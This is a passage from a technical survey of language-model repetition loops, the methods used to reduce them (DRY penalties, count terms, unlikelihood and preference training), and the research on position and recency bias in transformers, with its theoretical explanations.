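To protect formatting, DRY ends a match at a newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk and never penalises these "sequence breakers". When Weidmann and colleagues removed this exception on prompts for structured text, the share of steps at which DRY penalised a token required by the format rose from 1.2% to 28.4%.

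The main measure was the share of generation steps that extend a match of at least four tokens with earlier text. DRY reduced it from 12.4% to 6.5% on average across three models. Penalising random tokens equally often left it at 12.1%, so the improvement came from choosing the right tokens. The measure also counts legitimate repetition, and Weidmann invented the method being tested. However, human judges preferred DRY for avoiding loops in 48% of comparisons with ordinary sampling, preferred ordinary sampling in 7%, and saw no difference in the rest.

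### DRY's blind spot

Chen and Wang show that sequence breakers also prevent DRY from stopping some loops. If the longest stretch without a breaker has g tokens, a match can never exceed g − 1 tokens, and the penalty stops growing at

$$0.8\times 1.75^{g-3}\qquad (g\ge 3)$$

A line of JSON such as "city": "Oslo" has a breaker every few tokens. With g = 6, the penalty can't exceed 4.3 no matter how many times the line repeats. With g = 8, the limit is 13.1, which is enough to break nearly all the locks Chen and Wang measured.

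They tested this by inserting a colon after every g tokens of ordinary sentences. Of the passages locked under top-p alone, DRY left all of them locked at g = 2, 61% at g = 6 and 0.2% at g = 8. When they inserted semicolons, which are not breakers, DRY unlocked every passage. This is strong evidence that the breakers themselves caused DRY to fail. In free generation with six models, all 199 loops that occurred with DRY on had a g of 7 or less.

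Their solution is to count recurrences as well as measuring the length of the match. Suppose the last 24 tokens, breakers included, have occurred c times before with the same next token. The count term subtracts

$$0.8\times 3^{c-2}\qquad (c\ge 2)$$

from that token's score. The penalty is 0.8 for two earlier occurrences, 7.2 for four and 65 for six. A penalty of 38 would have broken every lock the researchers measured.

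The table compares four settings. The loop counts cover 1,800 structured responses from five models. The copying tasks, run on Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, required exact repetition, such as a chorus after every verse. MATH-500 is a set of math problems harder than those in GSM8K.

| Added to the default settings | Responses with a loop | Loops that reached the limit | MATH-500, Qwen3 4B | Copying tasks completed, of 320 |
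|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 348 | 319 | 83.0% | 246 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 | 68.8% | 46 |
| DRY and count term | 34 | 0 | 69.4% | 28 |
| Count term alone | 92 | 1 | 83.2% | 138 |

Adding the count term to DRY cut loops from 167 to 34, and the remaining loops ended before the limit. But with or without the count term, DRY lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points across two models and two sets of math problems. Its penalty starts when a token would complete a three-token repeat, and a derivation has to repeat the same expressions many times. In one solution, Qwen3 4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) and then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. On tasks that required the same note in every record, the models inserted extra spaces into later copies, which broke the match.

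This seems to conflict with Weidmann and colleagues' result for Llama 3 70B, whose GSM8K accuracy only fell from 92.1% to 92.0% with DRY. They used a much larger model, easier problems and a look-back of 1,024 tokens, while Chen and Wang used 4,096. With the look-back shortened to 1,024, Qwen3 4B still scored 9.2 points below its normal accuracy on MATH-500, so the look-back explains only part of the difference. A result from one large model is not enough to show that DRY is safe for mathematics.

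The count term alone looks like the better default for reasoning. However, four of the five models produced 4 to 7 percentage points fewer of the requested items with it than with DRY, which pushes a list towards new entries. Neither rule detects a loop that changes its wording. Responses in which more than half the lines were near-duplicates, but which had no verbatim loop, were slightly more common with both rules than with DRY alone. On Qwen3 4B, their share rose from 8.9% to 12.2%.

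### Training against repetition

Penalties correct the model's probabilities at every step, while training can change the probabilities themselves. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) add a second term to the usual loss. At position t, with true next token $x_t$ and preceding text $x_{<t}$, the loss becomes

$$L_t=-\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\alpha\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\bigl(1-P(c\mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

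$C_t$ contains the tokens that have already appeared in the text, except the true next token, and α sets the weight of the new term. An earlier token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69α to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.01α, so the network learns to give less probability to wrong repeats.

This version still trains only on human text. In a second version, the model continues a 50-word opening for 100 words, and the new term penalises words in that continuation that belong to repeated phrases. The researchers randomly mixed these updates with ordinary ones, for 1,500 in total. The table shows the share of four-word sequences that repeated an earlier one in the same text. For human text it was 0.6%.

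| Training on Wikitext-103 | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.6 |
| Penalty on human text | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.9 |
| Penalty on the model's own output | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.4 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.7 |

Training on the model's own output achieved most of the reduction without raising perplexity. This fits the earlier point that ordinary training never has a network continue text it generated itself.

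*The Difficulties of Text Generation using Autoregressive Language Models*, a blog post from the GPT-2 period, objects that there is no theoretical reason to expect a model that repeats less to match human language better. Perplexity rose after training with the penalty on human text, which supports this objection, but the result of training with it on the model's own output does not. Perplexity is a poor guide to looping because two models can predict human text about equally well and still differ greatly in how much they repeat.

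When both models used beam search, crowdworkers also preferred the fully trained model's text to the ordinary model's in 82% of comparisons. When the ordinary model used top-p sampling instead, they preferred the fully trained model's text in 59%, which was not statistically significant, so for them changing the decoding rule was nearly as good as retraining the model. A small group of language researchers, however, preferred the fully trained model's text in 83% of these comparisons.

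Xu and colleagues, who measured self-reinforcement, object that Welleck and colleagues' penalty on earlier tokens also discourages necessary repeats, such as names. Their own method, DITTO, targets whole sentences. They take a sentence from the training text, repeat it until the input is full, and train the model to make each copy less probable than the one before. For the l-th token after n copies, the loss is

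$$L_{n,l}=-\log\bigl(1-\lvert p_{n,l}-\lambda\,p_{n-1,l}\rvert\bigr)$$

Here $p_{n,l}$ is the model's probability for the token, and training treats the earlier probability $p_{n-1,l}$ as a fixed number. The loss is lowest when the new probability is λ times the old one. With λ = 0.5, a token that had a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after that, which is the reverse of self-reinforcement. Half of the updates use ordinary text, so the model still trains on repeating names and set phrases where they belong.

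DITTO reduced repetition without raising perplexity and improved news summaries. Its artificial examples contain only exact repeats of sentences, so they do not directly train a model to avoid loops of paraphrased ideas.

### Contrastive methods

Contrastive decoding favours tokens to which a larger model assigns a higher probability than a smaller one does. The idea is that both models tend towards dull or repetitive text, so the comparison should cancel out that tendency. In Weidmann and colleagues' tests, it appeared to increase repetition, since 14.5% of steps extended an earlier sequence, compared with 12.4% for ordinary sampling.

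That average is misleading because the researchers had no smaller partner for the smallest of the three models and compared it with itself. On the other two models, contrastive decoding scored 14.0% and ordinary sampling 15.7%. Contrastive decoding helped slightly there, though much less than DRY, which scored 8.5%.

Preference training is also contrastive, but it compares whole responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one such method, measures how far the model has shifted towards the better response relative to a frozen copy from before this stage. If the worse response contains a loop, the model learns to make that whole response less probable.

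### A case from text recognition

Cardoso and colleagues used DPO in this way for DharmaOCR, a pair of models that transcribe scanned documents in Brazilian Portuguese. They collected four model transcriptions and a reference for each page, had another model score them, and selected 49,170 pairs. Wherever possible, they kept looping transcriptions as the rejected half of a pair.

The first stage of training, on correct transcriptions alone, did not reliably prevent loops. On a test set of 496 pages, it raised the number of pages where Qwen2.5-VL 3B looped from 3 (0.60%) to 16 (3.23%). DPO then lowered it to 7 (1.41%). DPO also reduced loops from 8 pages to 1 in Nanonets-OCR2 3B, and from 80 to 20 in Gemma 3 4B.

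All five models in the study looped less after DPO, by 59% on average, but some of the counts are very small. The study had no version of DPO without looping examples, so it's unclear how much they contributed to the improvement. Transcription quality stayed about the same or improved in four models, but fell from 0.819 to 0.793 on a scale from 0 to 1 in Qwen2.5-VL 3B.

Even rare loops can waste a lot of time when a program handles many requests at once. Cardoso and colleagues estimated that three batches of documents would have taken 4%, 10% and 42% less time if each looping request had taken as long as an average one. Normal requests also took at least 15% longer on average while a loop was running, probably because the loop occupied memory that they needed.

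### Training fixes for reasoning models

Preference training and reinforcement learning also reduced loops in Liquid AI's small reasoning model far more than instruction tuning did. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) had already combined reinforcement learning with Welleck and colleagues' method to reduce repetition.

*FOCUS & RePAIR*, the study of pruned models, treats entering a loop and staying in it as separate problems. According to Chen and Wang, it links staying in a loop to how much probability the decoding rule leaves for other tokens, and uses fine-tuning to address both problems. Fine-tuning could complement a repetition penalty, which usually acts only after some text has repeated.

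Raising the temperature is only a stopgap for reasoning models, because it doesn't teach the model the step it failed to learn. Training with a reward for correct answers may do more, because it can teach some of those steps. It also discourages loops that a penalty on verbatim repetition would miss, since a response that keeps rephrasing the same idea until the length limit never reaches an answer and gets no reward.

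## Evidence that recent context counts for too much

A loop is an extreme case of the latest text determining what comes next. The end of the context can also sway a model that isn't repeating itself, for instance when the last example in a prompt influences its answer. This section covers that kind of recency bias, in which text has more influence because it is near the end of the context. "Recency" can also mean a preference for documents with recent dates, wherever they appear, or the ordinary reliance on nearby words to predict the next one, which is often correct.

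### Recent dates

In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 search results by relevance. The researchers then added invented publication dates, from 1926 for the top result to 2025 for the bottom one, and had each model rank the list again. The average date of the top ten results became 0.82 to 4.78 years later, depending on the model and the test set. Completely reversing the list would have made it 90 years later.

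The lowest-ranked passages received the newest dates and also came later in the prompt, so a preference for late positions could have caused part of this shift. A second experiment avoided this problem by keeping the order fixed. Four open models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other one 2025. On average, the models reversed up to 25% of their choices.

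### Nearby words

*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) measured how much altering the earlier context in various ways worsened an LSTM's predictions. An LSTM is an older kind of network that carries a running summary of the text from word to word.

Removing all context more than about 200 tokens back raised the network's perplexity by only about 1%. Shuffling the words within a 20-token stretch mattered only in the most recent 20 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence. Beyond 50 tokens, the network was insensitive to word order, but replacing the distant words with unrelated text still made its predictions worse, so it apparently retained the general topic but not the details.

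Much of this reliance on recent words is sensible. The choice between "a" and "the" depends mainly on the words around it, and the network used only about the last ten tokens to predict such words, compared with more than 200 for rare words. But it also failed to use some helpful earlier text. Adding a cache, which let the network copy earlier words, especially improved its predictions of words that had appeared only far back.

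### How to tell bias from proper use

One way to test whether a model gives recent context too much weight is to move the same information within the prompt and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a prompt contains several passages, one of which answers the question, and let A(k) be the model's accuracy when that passage is in position k. If the order of the passages carries no meaning, a model without position bias has the same A(k) for every k.

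### The last example in the prompt

A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples before the case that the model should handle. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 film reviews labelled Positive or Negative, followed by a new review to label. With four examples, changing only their order could move the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3%, which is close to chance, to 93.4%. They attributed this instability to three biases:

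- majority label bias, which favours the most frequent label in the prompt;
- recency bias, which favours labels near the end of the prompt;
- common token bias, which favours words that are common in the training text.

The most recent example in a prompt could outweigh the majority of examples. When one Negative example followed three Positive ones, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the new reviews Negative, although only half of them were. Recency also affected answers to factual questions, such as where a person was born. GPT-3 often repeated an answer from one of the four examples. It gave the first example's answer 8.5 percentage points more often than that answer was correct, the second's 8.3 points more often, the third's 14.3 and the fourth's 16.1.

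To correct the labels, Zhao and colleagues replaced the new review with a meaningless input such as "N/A". The model should then give both labels a probability of 50%, but after one prompt it gave Positive 61.8%. Their correction starts from a general formula for adjusting probabilities:

$$\hat q=\mathrm{softmax}(W\hat p+b),\qquad W=\mathrm{diag}(\hat p_{cf})^{-1},\quad b=0$$

Here $\hat p$ contains the label probabilities for the real input and $\hat p_{cf}$ those for the meaningless input, "N/A". The program divides each label's probability for the real input by its probability for "N/A" and picks the label with the larger ratio. If the model gives Positive a probability of 60% for a review, the ratios are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for Positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for Negative, so the answer becomes Negative. A review needs a Positive probability above 61.8% to count as Positive.

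Zhao and colleagues call this contextual calibration, although it doesn't compare confidence with accuracy. With four examples in the prompt, it raised the small GPT-3's average accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. The 175-billion-parameter version improved only from 93.6% to 94.3% on film reviews, but from 61.0% to 85.9% on sorting news by topic. The correction removes a bias towards one label whatever its cause, so these gains don't measure how much recency contributed to the problem.

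### Lost in the middle

Later models could read much longer prompts, and tests with these prompts gave more mixed evidence of a recency effect. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. For each question, the models received 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were the passages that a search program ranked as most relevant among those without the answer. The table gives the accuracy with 20 passages, with no passages, and with the answer passage alone.

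| Model | No passages | Answer in 1st | Answer in 10th | Answer in 20th | Answer passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 75.8% | 53.8% | 63.2% | 88.3% |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 68.6% | 55.3% | 55.0% | 83.4% |
| Claude 1.3 | 48.3% | 59.9% | 56.8% | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 53.7% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 81.9% |

In "Lost in the Middle", GPT-3.5-Turbo was slightly less accurate when the answer was in the tenth passage than when the model was given no passages. Its accuracy was higher when the answer was in the first or last passage, which produced the paper's well-known U-shaped curve. However, it was more accurate with the answer first than last, and LongChat gained nothing from having the answer last. Claude 1.3 did about equally well with the answer in either position, and only MPT did better with the answer last.

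The experiment also measures something slightly different from Zhao and colleagues' test. In their prompts, the last label biased the model towards wrong answers, so it clearly had too much influence. Here, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 63.2% when the passage containing the answer came last and 88.3% when it was given only that passage, so it didn't fully use the answer even at the end. The U-shape shows that the model makes too little use of information in the middle compared with information at the ends.

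Search results usually come in order of relevance, so favoring the first ones might be reasonable. Liu and colleagues therefore shuffled the passages that did not contain the answer and stated in the prompt that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the answer was at the start and rose slightly when it was elsewhere, but the U-shape remained. Putting the question before the passages as well as after them also made little difference. On a simpler task, looking up a random code in a long list, the same change brought every model close to a perfect score.

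The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 favoured only the end of its input, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions favoured both the beginning and the end. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier research found only recency bias because the models it tested, with fewer than a billion parameters, were too small to show primacy bias.

### Inputs that fill the context window

Some later studies found no weakness in the middle. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, attribute much of the disagreement to how much of the context window (the most text a model can take in at once) the inputs filled. Studies that found the U-shape used inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, while one that found no U-shape used about 100,000.

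They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each test had a short relevant text at the start, middle or end of unrelated text, which filled between 6% and 100% of the window. The relevant text might say that John's kitchen has a marble floor and that Ethan is in John's kitchen. A retrieval question asked about the kitchen floor, and a reasoning question asked whether Ethan was in a marble-floored room. The researchers measured the advantage of each end over the middle:

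$$\text{primacy}=A(\text{first})-A(\text{middle}),\qquad \text{recency}=A(\text{last})-A(\text{middle})$$

When the input filled up to about half of the context window, accuracy was higher with the relevant text at the start or end than in the middle. With longer inputs, the end kept its advantage, but the start lost its own and, on retrieval questions, became worse than the middle. In a nearly full window, accuracy therefore tended to rise the closer the relevant text was to the end. Llama 3 70B did best on reasoning questions when the relevant text was at the end and worst when it was at the start.

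Half the context window is 4,000 tokens for one of these models and 64,000 for another, so an input length that produces a U-shape in one model can produce plain recency bias in another. *HELMET* (2024) had already found a similar pattern with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with the most recent text, and when the input was long they often did better with the middle than the start, though some Llama 3 models still favoured the start.

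Most of the bias in reasoning seems to come from failing to find the relevant text. When Llama 3.1 70B answered the retrieval question correctly, it got 76% of the matching reasoning questions right, compared with 42% when it didn't. For several models, the text's position made little difference to reasoning once retrieval had succeeded.

### Larger models and written reasoning

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 20-passage test with newer models and also moved the correct option in multiple-choice questions from (A) to (D). They reported the gap between the best and worst positions:

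$$\Delta=\max_k A(k)-\min_k A(k)$$

The table gives this gap in percentage points for English questions, with the models' extended reasoning modes switched off. In the "step by step" column, the prompt asked the model to think step by step before answering.

| Model | Multiple choice, direct answer | Multiple choice, step by step | 20 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
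| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bias is stronger in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. This is true on the passage test, though most of the improvement there comes between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions answered directly, however, Qwen3 235B was more sensitive to position than Qwen3 8B. The gaps also tended to be larger in other languages. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points on Chinese multiple-choice questions, even when it worked step by step.

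The passage test used 500 questions per language, so a 2-point gap is about ten questions and could easily be chance. GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap in 2023 was 22 points. Li and colleagues' test was easier, however, because they filled their prompts with randomly chosen passages, while Liu and colleagues had picked misleadingly relevant ones. Older models still showed the U-shape with random passages, so the improvement is probably real, but these figures may exaggerate it. Twenty passages also fill little of a modern context window, so the result doesn't rule out recency bias in very long inputs.

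With extended reasoning, accuracy was nearly the same at every position. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. Without reasoning, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting passages in 38% of them and had missed the most relevant passage in 28%. Reasoning seems to help by making the model compare the passages before it answers, but it also makes responses slower and more expensive.

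Position may also matter less in real search applications, where misleading passages can appear in the favoured positions too. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites evidence that positional bias becomes very small in such settings.

### Instructions at the start of a long conversation

An instruction such as "Don't use any pronouns" should apply until the user withdraws it, but each new turn moves it further from the end of the context. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models using 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. When the first turn contained a single instruction, the share of responses that followed it fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it fell by up to 12%.

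Giving three instructions together led to an average fall of 38%, and adding them one at a time led to a fall of 63%. The 63% fall is partly due to the task getting harder, since the first response had to satisfy only one instruction and the last had to satisfy all three.

In conversations where a new instruction replaced the old one every five or ten turns, accuracy returned to its first-turn level after each replacement, even 40 turns in, and then declined again. A long conversation alone therefore doesn't prevent a model from following instructions, and distance from the instruction seems to matter. But accuracy declined faster after a replacement than at the start, so the earlier conversation also had some effect. Each response that breaks the instruction may also serve as an example for the next one. In the longest conversations, the first turn may simply have been cut off, because the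 program kept only a sliding window of text once a conversation exceeded a model's limit.

Larger models do better over shorter distances. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on conversations of 3 to 12 turns. The share of responses that both followed the original instruction and completed the current task fell only from 90.9% after 3 turns to 90.0% after 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an outlier, averaging 62.4%.

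In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still state the instruction correctly when asked. The information was available but had too little influence on the response. However, asking about an instruction draws the model's attention to it, so correct recall doesn't mean that the instruction had any effect beforehand.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested prompts in which other tasks followed a formatting instruction. Adding five math problems reduced the share of responses in which DeepSeek-V3.1 followed the instruction from 89.3% to 72.2%. Compliance fell most for instructions about the end of the response, such as a required closing phrase, and much less for bans on commas or particular words. It rose to 100% when the prompt began with a heading that marked the instruction as important and ended with a reminder.

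This is weak evidence about position, because the reminder prompts also dropped the original writing task and left the model with less to do. *DIAL* (2026), a study of methods for controlling a model's style and content, comes closer to testing position by comparing an instruction given only in the first turn with one restated in every turn. One of its models, trained to follow a short control line, stopped expressing the requested concept from the second turn onwards when the line appeared only in the first. Training on multi-turn conversations didn't fix this.

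### When the start counts for more

Multiple-choice questions provide the clearest recent evidence of primacy bias. Li and colleagues found that models generally did much better when the correct option came first than anywhere else. In their passage test, most models still did slightly better at the beginning and end than in the middle.

Models don't always do best with few-shot examples at the end of the prompt either. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (Cobbina and Zhou, 2025) tested ten open models with the whole block of examples at different positions in the prompt. Putting the block at the start gave the most accurate and stable results, with gains of up to 6 percentage points. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the last example has the most influence, because the last example in the block can still count for too much wherever the block is placed.

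Early text can also continue to influence a model later in a conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 models on tasks that the user either specified in full at the start or revealed over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average in the multi-turn version, and models that went wrong didn't recover. If the latest text always had the most influence, the later details should have corrected them.

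## Why position in the context matters to a transformer

Position effects favour the start of a prompt in some tests and the end in others, so they probably have more than one cause. Researchers have proposed several: the rule that a token can use only earlier tokens, the way a network encodes position, the extra attention the first token attracts, and the training text.

### Early tokens have more routes to the output

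The restriction of attention to the current and earlier positions is called the causal mask. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, argue that it gives early tokens an advantage that grows with depth:

1. In the first layer, the last position collects information directly from every token.
2. In the second layer, it collects from vectors that have already absorbed information from earlier positions. The first token now reaches it directly and also through every token in between, while the last few tokens have hardly any such detours.
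3. Each further layer multiplies these routes, and the first token gains most because every later position can attend to it.
4. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so none of the routes closes.

If $A^{(t)}$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer t, the share of each token in each position after T layers is given by the product

$$P=A^{(T)}\cdots A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$$

Wu and colleagues prove that the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text is about, as long as the learned matrices stay within fixed limits.

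Trained models don't behave like this, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Their proof leaves out the residual connection, which carries each position's existing vector forward so that a layer adds to it instead of replacing it. The connection favours the end of the context, because the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, and that vector keeps some information from its own position.

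Suppose a text has three tokens and each position spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see. The table gives each token's share in the last position.

| Layers | Attention only | Half attention, half residual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |
| 10 | 99.8%, 0.2%, 0.0% | 90%, 8%, 2% |

With the residual connection, two layers are enough to make influence U-shaped across positions. By ten layers the first token dominates, so a fixed residual share only delays that dominance. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga et al., 2026) proves that later tokens keep their influence if attention's share shrinks fast enough from layer to layer that its sum over all layers is finite.

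They then measured the real share in each layer of ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They used these shares to predict how much each of 256 tokens affects the next-token prediction, and compared the results with the measured effect of tiny changes to each token. To match the measurements, the influence predicted without residual connections would have to move by an average of 62% of the text's length. This distance was 60% with the share fixed at one half, and only 9% with the measured shares.

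Herasimchyk and colleagues also tested the theory on six of the models by making attention's output 20% weaker or stronger in every layer. The influence of the first and last tenth of the text changed in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons, although four of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero. These experiments measured influence, however, and a token can influence a prediction without helping the model answer correctly.

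### Does the U-shape exist before training?

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, measured the influence of each context position in a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights and found a U-shape, with high influence at the start and end and low influence in the middle. The most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential one. In the pretrained version the ratio was about 1,000, so training had not removed the dip. Chowdhury concludes that the U-shape is inevitable in deep networks of this kind.

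How much each position influences a transformer's output depends on the weights as well as on the causal mask and the residual connections. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, give simple examples, such as a network with a causal mask that has no preference for the start because its attention layers pass on nothing. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct a three-token case in which the middle token has 84% of the influence.

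In the untrained network, the peak at the end covers only the last token. That token is usually part of the question or the formatting, so this peak can't explain why a model makes good use of the last document. The peak spread over the final 10% to 15% of the text only after training.

### Distance penalties favour the end

Some networks encode position in a way that directly weakens attention to distant tokens. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, introduced ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", which subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each attention score:

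$$\text{score}_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j-m(i-j)$$

Here $q_i$ is the query at position i, $k_j$ is the key at position j, and m is the penalty per token. If four tokens would otherwise have equal scores and m is 1/2, the penalties are 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and softmax gives the tokens weights of 10%, 17%, 28% and 46%. A token 100 places back loses 50 points from its score, which practically removes it. But each head has its own m. In a model with eight heads, the values run from 1/2 down to 1/256, and at 1/256 the same token loses only 0.39 points.

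Rotary encodings (RoPE), a popular alternative, treat each pair of numbers in a query or key as a clock hand and turn it by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score depends on the angle between the query's hand and the key's hand, which changes with the distance between the two tokens. Hands that would point the same way at distance zero move apart as the distance grows, so the score falls. But the slowest hands turn by only about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, so their contribution falls by just 0.5% over 1,000 tokens.

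RoPE allows a model to favour recent text without forcing it to. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues argue in *Round and Round We Go!* (2024) that weakening distant connections is probably not the main reason RoPE is useful. They found that Gemma 7B uses RoPE's fast rotations to produce attention patterns based on position, but relies mostly on the slow rotations, which they suspect carry meaning.

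Wu and colleagues compared the encodings in small attention-only networks that had to find the matching item among eight and give its label. During training, the matching item was equally likely to be in any position. Deeper networks favoured early items more strongly under every encoding. A distance penalty like ALiBi's reduced this preference considerably, and RoPE reduced it less.

### Why longer inputs can shift the balance

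The causal mask and the distance penalty pull in opposite directions. For a network without residual connections, Wu and colleagues show that the influence of a token x places back is roughly proportional to

$$\binom{T+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}$$

The first factor counts the routes through T layers and grows with distance, while the second is the accumulated penalty. Their product peaks at a distance of about

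$$x^*=\frac{T}{e^m-1}$$

With 24 layers, influence peaks 37 tokens back for m = 1/2 and about 6,100 tokens back for m = 1/256. The first token has the most influence until the text grows longer than this distance, x*, and then loses influence as the text grows further.

This could help explain why the start of the input lost its advantage in Veseli and colleagues' tests once inputs filled more than half of the context window. But the formula puts the peak at a fixed number of tokens, whereas the shift came at a similar fraction of the window in models with very different window sizes. Veseli and colleagues suggest instead that models learn the U-shape from the mostly short texts they see in pretraining. Their experiments don't test either explanation.

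### Attention sinks

Many heads give most of their attention to the first token, even when it carries little meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The usual explanation is that softmax weights have to add up to 1, so a head must still put its weight somewhere when no token is relevant, and the first token is available to every position.

Wu and colleagues' theory predicts that attention sinks form at any token whose information can reach all the others. This fits experiments they cite, in which letting every position attend to a whole opening passage turned all of the passage's tokens into sinks. Replacing softmax with a function that can output zero also weakened the sinks.

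A high attention weight on a token doesn't guarantee that the token influences the output. If a head puts most of its weight on the first token and that token's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. An attention sink on the first token is therefore, by itself, a poor explanation for why a model makes better use of the first document.

In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested whether sinks matter for recall. They trained GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch to recall lists of 64 items, then disrupted the layers in which a head gave the first token more than 80% of its attention. Recall of whole lists got worse, especially for the first item, while recall of the last few items hardly changed. GPT-2 models that had learned both tasks lost their U-shape. The disruption affected entire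 attention layers, though, so the loss of the sinks may not explain all of the damage.

### What the training text rewards

Nearby words are often enough to predict the next token, so training gives a network little practice at finding information far back in the context. Press and colleagues' results fit this account. They tested models on Wikipedia articles with 3,072-token inputs. A model with ALiBi, which makes distant tokens harder to use, had a perplexity of 17.60, compared with 18.67 for a model with a standard position encoding. Making distant tokens harder to use therefore did not hurt prediction and probably helped.

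Salvatore and colleagues varied the training task. Models that learned to repeat a whole list, in any order, recalled nearly every item and usually began with the first. Models that learned to repeat only the last one to seven items favoured the end, as the task required. When GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their recall of whole lists became U-shaped. Llama 3.2 1B still recalled nearly everything but now started from either end of the list.

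The tendency to begin at the start of the list also depended on the network's architecture. A recurrent network, which processes the list from left to right, began with the first item, as GPT-2 did. T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, was about equally likely to begin with any item. These networks differ in other ways, but the result supports the causal-mask theory.

In Wu and colleagues' small networks, accuracy formed a U-shape across positions only when the matching item in the training data was always first or last. Trained on this data, a network with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favour the start but not the end. Both this result and Chowdhury's U-shape in an untrained network can hold, because Chowdhury measured influence and Wu and colleagues measured accuracy. A network can learn to find information in positions that start out with little influence.

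All of these tasks are artificial and use short lists. They show that training data can create position bias, but not how much of the bias in a large language model comes from its data.

### Measurements layer by layer

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, by Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, measures position effects in GPT-2, GPT-Neo 2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B. They moved a ten-word window along eight texts one word at a time, so that each word they analysed appeared in every position. At each layer, they estimated how much the vector at each position contributed to the score of the predicted next token.

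In the early layers, the last two positions accounted for 30% to 40% of the total, compared with 20% under an even spread. Their share rose with depth until nearly all of the total came from the last position. The first two positions had their largest share in the early layers, above 25% in Llama 3 and GPT-Neo. Shuffling the words of a story left the profiles almost unchanged, with correlations above 0.99, so the pattern doesn't depend on grammar or meaning. In 50-word windows, the middle positions also contributed noticeably less.

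The rise in recency is compatible with Wu and colleagues' theory that early tokens gain influence with depth, because the study and the theory measure influence differently. By the later layers, the vector at the last position already contains information from earlier tokens, and the study credits all of it to the last position. The model makes its prediction from that vector, so the final layer was almost bound to show a recency effect.

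Words such as "the" and "of" contributed relatively more near the end of the context, while nouns and verbs contributed relatively more at the start.

### Attention to whole documents

Single-token theories don't account for how search results divide a prompt into documents. Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Basin*, measured how much attention a question's tokens gave to each document in the prompt. In ten models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the first and last documents received more attention than those in the middle.

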